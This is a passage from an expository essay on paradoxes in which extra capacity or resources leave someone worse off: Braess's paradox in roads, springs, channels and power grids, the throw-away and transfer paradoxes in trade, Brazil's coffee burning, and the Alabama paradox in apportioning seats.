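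New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990. People had expected gridlock, but traffic reportedly flowed better than usual. That December, a *New York Times* article headlined "What if they closed 42nd Street and nobody noticed?" connected the episode with Braess's paradox. The comparison was between one day's traffic and a forecast, and Earth Day fell on a Sunday that year, when fewer people drive to work in Midtown.

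Seoul began demolishing an elevated motorway in the city centre in 2003 and replaced it with a stream and a park. Accounts of the project tend to stress how many cars disappeared. *The Price of Anarchy*, a 2008 post on the web forum MetaFilter, quotes a remark that apparently concerns an earlier closure in the same city. The speaker recalls that "car volumes dropped" when one of three tunnels had to shut, and attributes this to Braess's paradox. But the paradox is about the same number of drivers arriving sooner when a road closes, and a fall in the number of cars does not by itself show how long trips took.

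Gisches and Rapoport call the field evidence "mostly anecdotal", and that seems fair.

### The objection from disappearing traffic

Suppose two identical roads join a suburb to a city, and each takes 10 + 5x minutes when x units of traffic use it. Six units split evenly and take 25 minutes. If the city closes one road and everyone still drives, the trip takes 40 minutes, so the closed road was useful. But if warnings of gridlock persuade four of the six units to stay at home, the other two arrive in 20 minutes. A reporter on the open road would see faster traffic but not the people who gave up their trips.

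Slower driving alone can't deter enough trips to make the remaining ones faster than before. A lasting improvement therefore needs another cause, and Braess's paradox is one of several candidates.

- People may react to a warning or to the date, as on 42nd Street.
- They may travel at a different hour, so that the rush hour looks better and the rest of the day looks worse.
- They may switch to buses or trains, which can then run more often. This can be a real gain, but it works like the Downs–Thomson paradox and not like Braess's.
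- The city may change something else at the same time. Seoul overhauled its whole bus system in 2004, while the motorway works were under way.

Closing a road can also improve traffic on the streets it used to feed while making it worse elsewhere. A convincing test would time trips from door to door, between the same places and at the same hours, before, during and after the closure. It would also count the trips that people no longer made.

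Campaigners against road building sometimes mistakenly cite Braess's paradox to explain why new roads fill up. In Veitch Lister's *Braess's paradox and generated traffic*, a transport modeller objects that the two are different. A new road that attracts new trips may leave every driver as slow as before, but more people are now travelling, and they presumably think the trip worthwhile. In Braess's example, the same people make the same trips and take longer.

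### Computing which streets do harm

Another approach is to compute the user equilibrium on a real street map and then delete streets one at a time. In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) did this for the main roads of three cities. They took distances and numbers of lanes from Google Maps and assumed a standard type of delay formula. In their version, a street takes 20% longer to drive at capacity than when empty, and more than twice as long as when empty if it is 20% over capacity.

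| City | Trip | Vehicles per hour | One-way street segments | Segments whose closure speeds up traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Harvard Square to Boston Common | 10,000 | 246 | 6 |
| London | Borough to Farringdon | 10,000 | 217 | 7 |
| New York | Washington Market Park to Queens Midtown Tunnel | 18,000 | 319 | 12 |

So between 2% and 4% of the segments are harmful if everyone in the city makes the same trip. Youn and colleagues note that a different start and destination could change which streets are harmful and how many. Real streets carry thousands of different trips at once, and a segment that slows drivers from Harvard Square may be essential to others.

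The 30% figure usually quoted from Youn and colleagues' study refers to Boston's price of anarchy, which reaches 1.3 at worst. This means that when drivers choose their own routes, total travel time can be up to 30% higher than under the best possible assignment of routes. The study doesn't report how much time closing a street would save. Closures can't do better than the best assignment on the full network, so they can cut total travel time by at most 23%. Closing any single street would probably save far less.

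Fisk and Pallottino (1981) had also found examples of the paradox in a model of Winnipeg. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, use traffic data to estimate the gap between selfish and centrally directed routing. Traffic data are a better basis than an assumed formula, but, as with Pigou's two roads, such a gap doesn't show that any road makes traffic worse.

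### A weight that rises when the string is cut

The paradox also occurs in systems that involve no choices. *Paradoxical behaviour of mechanical and electrical networks* (Cohen and Horowitz, 1991) describes a weight hanging from a support by two springs, one below the other, joined by a short string. Each spring has zero length when unstretched and stretches 1 metre per newton of force. The weight pulls with half a newton, and the joining string is ⅜ m long. Two safety strings, each 1 m long, hang limp beside the springs. One runs from the support to the top of the lower spring, and the other from the bottom of the upper spring to the weight.

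1. While the linking string is whole, each spring carries the full half newton and stretches by ½ m. The weight hangs ½ + ⅜ + ½ = 1⅜ m below the support. Each safety string spans only ½ + ⅜ = ⅞ m, so it stays limp.
2. Someone cuts the linking string. Both safety strings pull tight, and there are now two separate paths from the support to the weight, each made of one spring and one safety string.
3. Each path carries half the weight, so each spring carries a quarter of a newton and stretches by only ¼ m.
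4. The weight now hangs 1 + ¼ = 1¼ m below the support. It has risen by 12.5 centimetres.

The weight rises, though most people expect it to drop. The springs used to hang end to end, each carrying the whole load, and now they hang side by side and share it.

The springs and strings correspond exactly to Braess's network, with force as traffic and the length of each piece as travel time. A spring is like a narrow road because it gets longer with load, and a string is like a long road that always takes the same time. The linking string is the cross link. Two taut paths must be equally long, just as two routes in use must take equally long. With this weight, the paradox appears for any linking string between 25 and 75 cm. It is largest at 50 cm, where cutting the string raises the weight by 25 cm. With a heavier weight and a linking string of zero length, the weight hangs 4/3 as far down before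 the cut as after it. This is also the largest factor by which Braess's paradox can increase drivers' travel times when those times are linear in traffic.

The springs store ¼ joule at the start and 1/16 joule at the end. A third of the energy they lose lifts the weight, and the rest turns into heat. The system always settles where its total energy is lowest, and the weight's height determines only part of that total.

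Traffic behaves similarly. Youn and colleagues explain that drivers who choose their own routes unknowingly settle into the pattern that minimises a certain sum. A road that takes af + b minutes with traffic f adds af²/2 + bf to this sum and af² + bf to total travel time. An extra road can never raise the sum, but it can raise total travel time. In Braess's example with 6 units of traffic, opening the cross link lowers the sum from 399 to 386 and raises total travel time from 498 to 552.

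Cohen and Horowitz also give an electrical version. Resistors replace the springs, and Zener diodes, which hold a fixed voltage while current flows through them, replace the strings. At a current of half an ampere, adding a path raises the voltage across the circuit from 1¼ to 1⅜ volts. This can't happen in a circuit made only of ordinary resistors or a network made only of such springs. Some of the parts must have a voltage or length that doesn't grow in proportion to the current or force.

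These demonstrations show that the mechanism does not require selfishness, since a spring has no interests. It requires only that the load divide until the paths in use are equal. The demonstrations do not show anything about welfare, because a weight that hangs 12.5 cm higher is no better or worse off. The apparatus also has no counterpart to a commuter who stays at home or a city that refunds a toll. To say that Braess's drivers are harmed, one has to add the obvious assumption that they would rather arrive sooner.

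### Channels and power lines

In *Braess's paradox and programmable behaviour in microfluidic networks*, Case, Liu and colleagues (2020) built a version with water. Two channels, each a fraction of a millimetre wide, run side by side from high pressure to low, and a short channel joins them halfway. One of the two contains a row of tiny pillars near its outlet. Eddies form behind the pillars as the water speeds up, so the pressure needed to drive the water rises roughly with the square of the flow rate.

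In the channel network studied by Case and colleagues, opening the linking channel increases the total flow of water at low pressure. Above a critical pressure, the water in the link reverses direction, and an open link then lowers the total flow, by up to 10% in simulations. The experimental network had 20 pillars and a valve on the link. When Case and colleagues closed the valve at two different pressures above the critical one, the flow through both outlets rose each time. A road link can likewise help or harm, depending on the amount of traffic.

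Braess's paradox matters most in practice for power grids. All the generators on an alternating-current grid have to turn in step, and the lines between them keep them synchronized. In 2012, Dirk Witthaut and Marc Timme showed in a computer model that adding a line can make a grid lose this synchrony. *Nonlocal failures in complex supply networks by single link additions* (2013) points out that in a real grid the generators that fell out of step would shut down automatically, which could cause a major blackout. *Predicting the occurrence of Braess paradox in the synchronization threshold* (2026) gives a method for sorting proposed lines into helpful and harmful ones without recalculating the whole grid's state for each one.

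A simpler danger is that upgrading one line can overload another. Schäfer, Pesch and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Braess' Paradox in power grids*, connected two generators and two motors in a ring in the laboratory, then upgraded one of the four lines so that it carried more current. The load fell on a neighbouring line but rose on one farther away. Supply and demand at each point had not changed, so the extra power on the upgraded line had to travel in a loop around the ring. It added to the load on lines where the existing flow ran in the same direction and reduced it where the flow ran in the opposite direction.

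One rule of thumb for identifying harmful upgrades uses the shortest loop that contains both the line to be upgraded and the busiest line in the grid. If the extra flow around this loop would run in the same direction as the traffic on the busiest line, the rule predicts that the upgrade will be harmful. In simulations of four kinds of network, the rule correctly identified between 72% and 89% of the harmful upgrades and was wrong in roughly 3% to 11% of cases. In the remaining cases, it gave no answer because equally short loops pointed in opposite directions.

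Schäfer and colleagues use "Braess' paradox" for any case where extra capacity makes a network perform worse, including by increasing the load on one line. This is looser than Braess's result, in which every driver loses, so it raises the question of who bears the loss. In their simulation of the German grid at the windiest hour of a scenario year, a planned upgrade near Gütersloh by the operator Amprion relieved part of its network but pushed more power through a corridor whose unreinforced lines belonged mostly to another operator, Tennet. A planned direct-current line from the port of Emden to the Ruhr badly overloaded an older line that feeds it. The national plan already included strengthening the older line, and the simulated overload disappears if that work is done first.

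## How more goods to sell, or a gift, can leave a trader poorer

Traders can harm one another through prices, much as drivers in Braess's network do through congestion. A trader with more to sell may push the price so low that the larger stock is worth less than a smaller one would be.

*A note on Gale's example* (Aumann and Peleg, 1974) describes a trader who gains by throwing goods away. Alice owns 20 units of good x, Bob owns 10 units of good y, and they have the same tastes. They trade at competitive equilibrium prices, and Alice ends up with 4 units of x and 2 of y. If she throws away 10 units of x before the market opens, she ends up with 5 of each.

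### Why Alice gains by destroying x

These numbers fit the utility function u = −(1/x² + 1/y²) for both traders. More of either good is always better, but a trader who is short of one good gains little from getting more of the other.

With these tastes, each trader buys or sells until the price of x, measured in units of y, equals (y/x)³. Both face the same price, so both hold the goods in the same proportion, which must be the proportion in the whole market. If Alice brings X units of x, the price of x is therefore (10/X)³. Her stock is worth X·(10/X)³ = 1000/X² units of y, and Bob's is worth 10. Alice's share of the total wealth, and so of each good, is

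(1000/X²) / (1000/X² + 10) = 1/(1 + (X/10)²).

The last column of the table gives the amount that would leave Alice equally well off if she had that much of each good.

| x that Alice brings | Price of x in y | Alice's share | Alice's bundle | Equally good equal amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.125 | 20% | 4 x, 2 y | 2.53 of each |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 5 x, 5 y | 5 of each |
| 7.07 | 2.83 | 67% | 4.71 x, 6.67 y | 5.44 of each |
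| 5 | 8 | 80% | 4 x, 8 y | 5.06 of each |

Alice does best with about 7.07 units, so she should destroy almost two thirds of her 20. She would be better off even with only 2 units than with all 20. If her harvest doubles from 10 to 20, she goes from 5 units of each good to 4 of one and 2 of the other, while Bob goes from 5 of each to 16 and 8.

The trader gains from discarding goods only if she does so before the market opens, because after trading at a price of 0.125 she has no surplus left to discard. The smaller supply must also raise the price, since destroying half her stock at a fixed price would halve her wealth. If she can discard publicly, a harvest above 7.07 does her no harm.

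Alice would do better still if she could keep some of her x off the market without destroying it. At a price of 1, Bob would buy 5 units of x for 5 of y, and she would keep the other 15. But at that price, a trader with 20 units who treats the price as fixed wants to sell 10, and Bob buys only 5, so the price falls. Destroying x prevents Alice from selling it.

This is even harder if "Alice" stands for a thousand small farmers with 0.02 units each. A farmer who destroys half their harvest raises the price by about 0.15% and loses nearly half their wealth. They would all gain if everyone destroyed half, but each would rather let the others do it.

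### What one more unit is worth to its owner

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose a trader owns some amount of a good, consumes part of it and sells the rest. One more unit adds its price p to the trader's wealth, but also lowers the price slightly. The trader loses that price drop on every unit they sell. They lose nothing on the units they consume, since they never meant to sell those. They may adjust their consumption to the new price, but for a small change the gain from doing so is negligible because they had already chosen the best mix. Measured in money, or in whatever good serves as money, the extra unit is therefore worth

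price + (change in price × net sales).

An extra unit normally lowers the price. When Alice has 20 units, the price is 0.125, and another unit lowers it by about 0.019. She sells 16 units, so the lower price loses her about 0.3 units of y, while the extra unit adds only 0.125, leaving her poorer by about 0.175. At 7.07 units, the gain and the loss are both 2.83, so that is her best amount.

FRD (2026), in *Notes on the General Equilibrium*, derives the formula for people whose utility is linear in money. Their demand for the good then depends only on its price, which makes the price change easy to calculate. Let S be the total supply and ε the price elasticity of total demand, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. One more unit raises supply by a fraction 1/S, so the price must fall by a fraction 1/(εS) for buyers to take it. If the owner's net sales are n, the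 extra unit is worth

p·(1 − n/(εS)).

This is negative, so the owner loses from an extra unit, when the elasticity of total demand, ε, is less than the owner's net sales as a share of total supply, n/S.

Suppose a country sells 50 of the world's 100 tonnes of a spice at a price of 4, and the price elasticity of demand is 0.25. Selling another tonne lowers the price by about 0.16. The country earns about 4 on the extra tonne but loses about 8 on its other 50, so it is about 4 worse off. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would roughly break even.

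Giving a trader a large enough share of the good to sell can make them lose only if demand is inelastic, although FRD suggests it always can. The trader's share of the total supply, n/S, can't exceed 1, so an elasticity of 1 or more rules out the loss.

### Growth that makes a country poorer

Bhagwati (1958), in *Immiserizing Growth*, applied this idea to whole countries. A growing country may export more and so lower the price of its exports relative to its imports, called its terms of trade. If this price falls far enough, the country ends up poorer than before it grew.

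Suppose a country exports all its coffee and spends the proceeds on imports, and the elasticity of foreign demand is 0.5. If it exports 10% more, the price falls by about 17%. It earns about 9% less and can afford 9% fewer imports.

Bhagwati's model is more general because the country can also produce some of the goods it imports. To test whether growth does harm, he supposes that the price of imports rises just enough to cancel the gain from growth. The country's demand for imports then changes because growth may raise its own output of those goods, and the higher price leads its consumers to buy less of them and its producers to make more. If the country still wants more imports than foreigners will supply at that price, the price rises further and the country loses.

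This is more likely if the country makes few of the goods it imports, and if its consumers and producers respond little to prices. But Bhagwati shows that the loss also requires at least one of two further conditions:

- Foreigners supply less when the price of their goods rises. This happens if they spend less on the growing country's exports when those get cheaper, as in the coffee example.
- Growth reduces the country's own output of the goods it imports, at unchanged prices. For example, a growing workforce can draw land out of farming and into an industry that uses more labour.

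*Immiserizing Growth As Seen By Bhagwati, Samuelson, And Others* (2007) links Bhagwati's case with developing countries that grow by selling more of their traditional exports when international demand is unfavourable.

A government that controls the country's trade can prevent the loss, for example by setting the export tax or tariff that is best for the country before and after it grows. As long as foreigners are willing to make the same trades as before, the country can repeat its old trade and leave the extra output unused. This free-disposal argument fails for price-taking producers because none of them can choose the country's total exports.

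### Burning coffee in Brazil

In the early 1930s, Brazil grew more than half of the world's coffee, and very large harvests coincided with the Great Depression. The government bought up coffee, partly with the proceeds of a tax on exports, and burned it or dumped it in the sea. Between 1931 and 1944 it destroyed about 78 million bags of 60 kilos each, roughly three years of world consumption. Coffee keeps for years, so if the government had only stored it, buyers would have expected it to be sold later.

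The formula suggests why this might have been profitable. Suppose, for example, that Brazil sold 60% of the world's coffee and the elasticity of demand was 0.25. Each extra bag sold would then have reduced Brazil's revenue by 1.4 times the price of a bag.

But other growers could respond to a higher price by planting more. If they have 40% of the market and raise their output by η% for every 1% rise in price, Brazil loses from an extra bag only if 0.25 + 0.4η is less than 0.6. Burning coffee therefore pays if η is 0.5, which makes the left side 0.45, but not if η is 1, which makes it 0.65. Coffee trees take several years to bear fruit, so other growers' response would have been weak at first and stronger later. Growers in Colombia and elsewhere did expand while Brazil held coffee off the market.

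The New York price of coffee was above 20 cents a pound in 1929 and stayed around 10 cents for most of the 1930s, but nobody knows how low it would have gone if Brazil hadn't burned coffee. The episode is good evidence that a large seller can treat part of its own harvest as a burden, but it doesn't show that Brazil as a whole came out ahead.

### What rules the loss out

A small trader cannot lose from their own windfall unless demand is almost completely unresponsive to price. A farmer who sells a millionth of the wheat crop loses from a larger harvest of their own only if the elasticity of demand is below one millionth.

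Small farmers can still lose when they all have a good harvest. In 1699 the English writer Charles Davenant published an estimate, usually credited to Gregory King, that a harvest one tenth smaller than normal raises the price of grain by three tenths. The smaller harvest would then sell for 17% more in total, since 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. Each farmer would prefer to have a large harvest in a year when everyone else's is poor.

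Tastes can also rule out the loss, even for a large trader. Suppose Alice and Bob have Cobb–Douglas preferences, meaning they spend fixed shares of their wealth on each good, in this case half on each. Then Bob always spends 5 of his 10 units of y on x, whatever the price. Alice gets those 5 units and keeps half of her x. She ends up with 10 x and 5 y if she starts with 20 units of x, but only 5 x and 5 y if she starts with 10, so in this economy she would never destroy anything.

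This works because Bob doesn't keep more of his y when x gets cheaper, so he trades at least as much of it for x as before. His behavior is the two-good case of gross substitutability, the condition that when the price of one good rises, demand for every other good stays the same or goes up. In the Aumann–Peleg example, by contrast, he trades 5 units of y when Alice brings 10 units of x, but only 2 when she brings 20.

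Polterovich and Spivak (1982), in *Gross Substitutability Mappings in Economic Equilibrium Theory*, prove a strong version of this result. If every consumer's demand satisfies gross substitutability and never falls when income rises, no trader can gain by destroying goods or giving them away before the market opens. If a group of traders does so, at least one member fails to gain, even if the members also redistribute goods among themselves.

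They also give a simple test for utility functions that add up a separate term v(x) for each good. The condition holds if x·v′(x) never falls as x grows, where x is the amount of the good and v′(x) is its marginal utility.

| Utility from each good | x·v′(x) | Gross substitutes? |
|---|---|---|
| √x | √x/2, which rises | Yes |
| log x (Cobb–Douglas) | 1, which is constant | Yes |
| −1/x² | 2/x², which falls | Not guaranteed |

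Cobb–Douglas is the borderline case. If the traders are even slightly less willing to substitute one good for the other, with v(x) = −1/x^k for some small positive k, a large enough harvest makes Alice worse off. The total supply of y limits how well off the two traders can be together, and her share of y shrinks towards zero as her harvest grows.

Mantel's (1984) *Substitutability and the welfare effects of endowment increases* also examines the link between substitutability and the effects of having more. The substitutability conditions are demanding because many goods are complements, such as cars and petrol, an example Polterovich and Spivak give. They also report a proof that most exchange economies can be manipulated by some group that redistributes its goods among its members before trading. This result doesn't imply that a typical trader could gain by destroying goods alone.

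### When a gift enriches the giver

In the transfer paradox, one country gives wealth to another, and after prices adjust, the donor is better off and the recipient worse off. *The Transfer Paradox* (Kang and Rasmusen, 2016) traces the subject to a 1929 debate between John Maynard Keynes and Bertil Ohlin about the effects of German reparations after the First World War. Wassily Leontief gave the first rigorous example in 1936.

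In one of Kang and Rasmusen's examples, three countries trade apples and butter. Each consumes the two goods in a fixed proportion, so its butter consumption measures its welfare.

| | Donor | Recipient | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples consumed per unit of butter | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Endowment | 100 apples | 100 butter | 100 apples |
| Butter consumed before the gift | 33⅓ | 50 | 16⅔ |
| Butter consumed after a gift of 20 apples | 40 | 40 | 20 |

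The gift lowers the price of butter from 2 apples to 1. The adjustment works as follows:

1. At the old price, the donor is poorer and buys 6⅔ fewer units of butter. The recipient is richer and consumes 5 more. This leaves 1⅔ units unsold, so the price of butter falls.
2. The fall hurts the recipient, which sells butter, and helps the other two countries, which buy it. When the price reaches 1.6 apples, the recipient is back at 50 units of butter, where it started.
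3. The market still hasn't cleared, because the three countries together want only about 98.6 of the 100 units. The price keeps falling until it reaches 1.

The third country keeps the price of butter falling even after the recipient has lost the whole benefit of the gift. It gains from cheaper butter, but it wants four apples with every unit of butter, so it uses most of its gain to consume more of its own apples. It therefore exports fewer apples. This raises the price of apples, which benefits the donor because the donor sells apples too.

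The same calculation for a gift of t apples gives a butter price of (200 − 4t)/(100 + t). The donor's butter consumption is (100 + t)/3, the recipient's is (100 − t)/2, and the third country's is (100 + t)/6. Each apple given away therefore raises the donor's consumption by a third of a unit of butter and lowers the recipient's by half a unit, until t = 50, when butter becomes free.

The recipient can't protect itself by throwing the gift away. If it destroys the 20 apples, apples become scarcer, the price of butter falls to about 0.18 apples, and the recipient is left with 8.2 units of butter. It would do better to refuse the gift. If it has already accepted, it could destroy some of its own butter instead. Destroying one unit raises the nearest equilibrium price of butter from 1 to about 1.19 apples and the recipient's consumption from 40 to about 43.

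A gift can also benefit both the donor and the recipient at the expense of others. In another of Kang and Rasmusen's examples, the donor and the recipient both export apples, and a gift of 20 apples halves the price of butter. Both countries then consume a third more, while the country that exports butter consumes a third less. Kang and Rasmusen attribute this pattern to David Gale, whose 1974 example prompted Aumann and Peleg's note.

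### Why two countries are usually not enough

With only two countries, the donor and the recipient can't both gain, because there is no third country to lose. This restricts the paradox so much that no gift, whatever its size, can leave the donor exactly as well off as before. Suppose one did. Equilibria are Pareto efficient, so the recipient would also be exactly as well off as before. With ordinary tastes, both would then consume the same bundles at the same prices as before. But the donor has given something away, so it can no longer afford its old bundle at the old prices.

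If the equilibrium changes gradually as the gift grows, the donor's welfare must therefore stay either below or above its starting level. Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1947 that it stays below whenever the equilibrium is stable. An equilibrium is stable if prices return to it after a small disturbance, assuming they rise for goods in short supply and fall for goods in surplus. At an unstable equilibrium with two goods, raising the price of a good increases the excess demand for it.

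Balasko proved Samuelson's claim for two goods in 1978 and for any number of goods in *The transfer problem* (2014). The later proof gives each equilibrium an index of +1 or −1. With two countries, a small gift helps the donor exactly when the index is −1, and every such equilibrium is unstable. Balasko also shows that the paradox can occur only if the countries trade a lot with each other. Demuynck, De Rock and Ginsburgh, in *The Transfer Paradox in Welfare Space* (2015), describe equilibria by the weight each country's welfare receives instead of by prices, and find that the stable equilibria are exactly the ones without the paradox.

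Kang and Rasmusen illustrate this with a donor who owns 50 apples and a recipient who owns 40 units of butter. Their economy has three equilibria, and the middle one is unstable. The donor gives away half an apple.

| | Butter price, before → after | Donor's utility | Recipient's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive butter (stable) | 5.07 → 5.19 | 70.0 → 68.6 | 130.3 → 130.6 |
| Middle price (unstable) | 0.75 → 0.59 | 132.3 → 136.5 | 99.9 → 93.6 |
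| Cheap butter (stable) | 0.28 → 0.36 | 147.0 → 143.6 | 67.3 → 78.1 |

The recipient spends its extra income on butter, and the donor's demand for butter doesn't depend on its income, so the gift raises total demand for butter. At the two stable equilibria the price rises, which hurts the donor because the donor buys butter. Near the unstable equilibrium, excess demand rises with the price, so the price has to fall to clear the market.

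Prices probably would not get there. At the old price of 0.75 the gift creates a shortage of butter, so the price should rise until it reaches 5.19, where the donor's utility is 68.6 and the recipient's is 130.6. Bhagwati, Brecher and Hatta (1987), in *The Global Correspondence Principle*, prove more generally that with two countries and two goods, if prices adjust step by step in this way, the recipient gains from a gift of any size, whether or not the starting point is stable.

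The donor could also gain if the gift moved the economy from one stable equilibrium to another, for example from expensive butter to cheap butter, which would raise the donor's utility from 70.0 to 143.6. But a gift of half an apple could cause this move only by changing what people expect, and Kang and Rasmusen note that talk could do that just as well.

### Giving compared with destroying

In Kang and Rasmusen's third example, the donor owns 100 apples and 20 units of butter, the recipient owns 20 apples and 100 units of butter, and the third country owns 80 units of butter. The donor consumes two units of butter with each apple, the recipient consumes one, and the third country consumes three. At first a unit of butter costs one apple, and the donor consumes 80 units of butter.

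If the donor gives away 11.75 apples, the price of butter falls to 0.59. The donor could get the same price by destroying only 3.7 apples.

| Butter consumed | Donor | Recipient | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Donor gives away 11.75 apples | 91.9 | 57.0 | 51.1 |
| Donor destroys 3.7 apples | 99 | 50 | 51 |

Giving apples away moves the price less than destroying the same number, because the recipient eats some of the donated apples and trades the rest for butter, which partly offsets the fall in the donor's demand for butter. The donor can also destroy its own apples without anyone's consent, whereas another country has to accept a gift.

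Kang and Rasmusen argue that immiserizing growth depends on how much of a good reaches the market, while the transfer paradox depends on how a change in income affects each country's demand. For immiserizing growth, it therefore matters which good the country has more of. In the transfer paradox, a gift of 20 units of butter has the same effect as the gift of 11.75 apples, because the two are worth the same at the new price.

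Kang and Rasmusen also cite a 1983 result by Bhagwati, Brecher and Hatta that the transfer paradox can't occur when countries set optimal tariffs against each other. Tariffs raise the price of a country's exports relative to its imports without wasting anything, so a country that can use them has little reason to burn its crop or give it away.

### The transfer paradox in a laboratory

Kamei (2020), in *Transfer Paradox in a General Equilibrium Economy*, tested this third example with 192 students at the University of York. The goods were money and iron, and each student was a donor, recipient or third party. Some students traded in groups of three and others in groups of fifteen, with five people in each role.

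Five prices were possible: 0.2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Students stated in advance how much iron they would buy or sell at each of them. The computer then picked the price at which the group's supply and demand were closest. The experiment had three parts:

1. The students traded with their original endowments.
2. The donors had to give 20 units of money to the recipients before trading.
3. The donors chose whether to make this gift. In the large groups, the five donors decided by majority vote.

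In theory, the gift should lower the price of iron from 1 to 0.2. The donor's payoff should rise from 80 to 120, the recipient's should fall from 60 to 50, and the third party's from 60 to 30. The median choices in the large groups produced these prices and payoffs. In the small groups, the median choices left the price at 1 after the forced gift, so the donors lost and the recipients gained. In the third part, when the donors chose to give, the paradox also appeared in the small groups.

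In that part, 58% of donors in the small groups made the gift, and 50% of those in the large groups voted for it. Kamei's 2021 revision gives the share as half of the donors. Of the donors who had earned more in the second part than in the first, 74% in the small groups and 69% in the large groups chose to give. Among the other donors, none in the small groups and 14% in the large groups did. Mathematical ability seems to have mattered little, so the donors probably learned from their earnings without working out the theory. Women were more likely to give in most of Kamei's analyses, which may reflect generosity.

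The evidence is weaker than the median results suggest. Individual students made very different choices, and all five prices occurred in some groups. The median donor gained from the forced gift in five of the eight sessions, two with small groups and three with large ones. Pooling the sessions gives a one-sided p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. The short list of prices also mattered, since a market that would have cleared at 0.5 had to settle at either 0.2 or 1. Kamei chose tastes and endowments that make the paradox large. The experiment shows that people can produce the paradox when the conditions for it hold, but not how often real economies meet those conditions.

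### Evidence from real economies

Kamei considers it almost impossible to test the transfer paradox with real-world data, because researchers can't control everything else that affects prices. They would need to estimate what prices would have been without the gift, and how each country's demand depends on its income. Most foreign aid is also small compared with world trade in any one good, so it is unlikely to move prices enough to offset the donor's loss.

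Food aid is a more plausible case. In 1954 the United States began a large programme to ship surplus grain abroad, which also helped support grain prices at home. Critics argued that the shipments lowered prices for farmers in the recipient countries. But lower prices also help people who buy food, so a loss to farmers doesn't show that the whole country became poorer.

The evidence for the throw-away paradox and immiserizing growth is somewhat better, because economists can estimate both quantities in the formula, a seller's market share and the elasticity of demand. Sellers also sometimes destroy crops, as Brazil did. But a government that destroys a crop may be trying to protect growers at the expense of taxpayers and consumers, so its decision does not prove that the country gains.

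## Division rules that give someone less when there is more to share

In a market, a larger harvest can hurt its owner by lowering the price. When a formula divides a total among a group, an increase in the total can also leave some members with less. They can't protect themselves by throwing the extra away, because it belongs to the whole group.

A division rule is resource monotonic if nobody gets less utility when there is more to share. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Competitive division of a mixed manna* that without this property, someone has an incentive to sabotage the discovery of new goods. For example, a farmer who would get less water if the village dug another well has a reason to vote against it.

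### Losing a seat in a bigger parliament

A state's quota is its exact proportional share of the seats in a parliament, which is usually not a whole number. Under the largest-remainder rule, each state gets its quota rounded down, and the leftover seats go, one each, to the states with the largest fractional parts. Americans call this Hamilton's method because Alexander Hamilton proposed it to the US Congress in 1792.

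Procaccia (2025), in *Apportionment in the 19th Century*, gives an example with three states.

| State | Population | Quota for 10 seats | Seats | Quota for 11 seats | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4.286 | 4 | 4.714 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 4.286 | 4 | 4.714 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 1.429 | 2 | 1.571 | 1 |

Rounding down gives the states 4, 4 and 1 seats in both cases. With 10 seats, one is left over, and C gets it because it has the largest fraction. With 11 seats, two are left over, and A and B now have the largest fractions. C loses a seat even though its quota has gone up.

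All three quotas grow by a tenth, which adds more to 4.286 than to 1.429, so the fractional parts of the large states' quotas overtake C's. McCune (2026), in *A Geometric View of Some Apportionment Paradoxes, Revisited*, notes that with three states, only the smallest can lose a seat this way.

In 1880 C. W. Seaton, the chief clerk of the US Census Office, calculated the largest-remainder result for every House of Representatives from 275 to 350 seats. Alabama got 8 seats in a House of 299 and 7 in a House of 300. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy explains that every quota rose by about 0.33%, which added more to the larger quotas of Illinois and Texas than to Alabama's, so their remainders overtook Alabama's.

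| State | Quota for 299 seats | Seats | Quota for 300 seats | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 7.646 | 8 | 7.671 | 7 |
| Texas | 9.640 | 9 | 9.672 | 10 |
| Illinois | 18.640 | 18 | 18.702 | 19 |

Illinois and Texas each gained a seat, one new and one taken from Alabama. This is called the Alabama paradox. Congress worked around it by choosing a House of 325 seats. According to the Census Bureau's *Apportionment Legislation 1840*, the largest-remainder rule and a rival method proposed by Daniel Webster agree at that size.

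The problem recurred after the 1900 census. As the House size increased from 382 to 391 seats, Maine's delegation would have switched repeatedly between three and four, according to Caulfield, in *Apportioning Representatives in the United States Congress*. Colorado would have received three seats at every size from 350 to 400 except 357, where it would have received two. The chair of the responsible House committee, an opponent of Colorado's Populists, proposed a House of 357. The proposal failed, and Congress replaced the largest-remainder rule with Webster's method and a House of 386, in which no state lost a seat.

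The paradox is fairly rare for any single added seat. McCune calculates that with three states and every population split equally likely, adding one seat to a large parliament has a 1/36 chance (about 2.8%) of taking a seat from one of the states. With 10 seats the probability is about 2.6%. But a legislature can choose among dozens of sizes, so a politician looking for one that hurts a particular state has many chances to find it.

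### What it costs to avoid the Alabama paradox

Divisor methods, such as Webster's, assign seats one at a time, each to the state with the highest priority. A state's priority is its population divided by a number that grows with the seats it already has. For a state with s seats, that number is s + ½ under Webster's method and √(s(s + 1)) under the Huntington–Hill method, which Congress adopted in 1941.

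Divisor methods can't produce the Alabama paradox, because the first 299 seats go to the same states whether the House has 299 seats or 300. In Procaccia's example, the Huntington–Hill method gives the tenth seat to C, whose priority of 2/√2 = 1.41 is higher than the large states' 6/√20 = 1.34. The eleventh seat goes to A or B, which are tied, and C keeps its two seats.

The drawback is that a state can end up more than a whole seat away from its quota. Jefferson's method, which divides by s + 1, gave New York 40 seats after the 1830 census, although its quota was 38.59. Wunder and Cutrone (2026), in *Probability of Quota Violations in Divisor Apportionment Methods with Nonzero Allocations*, study three states that must each get at least one seat. Under the Webster and Huntington–Hill methods, the probability that some state gets neither its quota rounded down nor its quota rounded up approaches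 about 19% as the number of seats grows. Their calculation assumes that the smallest state is tiny compared with the other two, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in the House.

In 1975 Michel Balinski and Peyton Young published a method that always respects quotas and avoids the Alabama paradox, in which a state loses a seat when the House grows. Population monotonicity is harder to satisfy. It requires that a state whose population has not fallen never lose a seat to one whose population has not grown.

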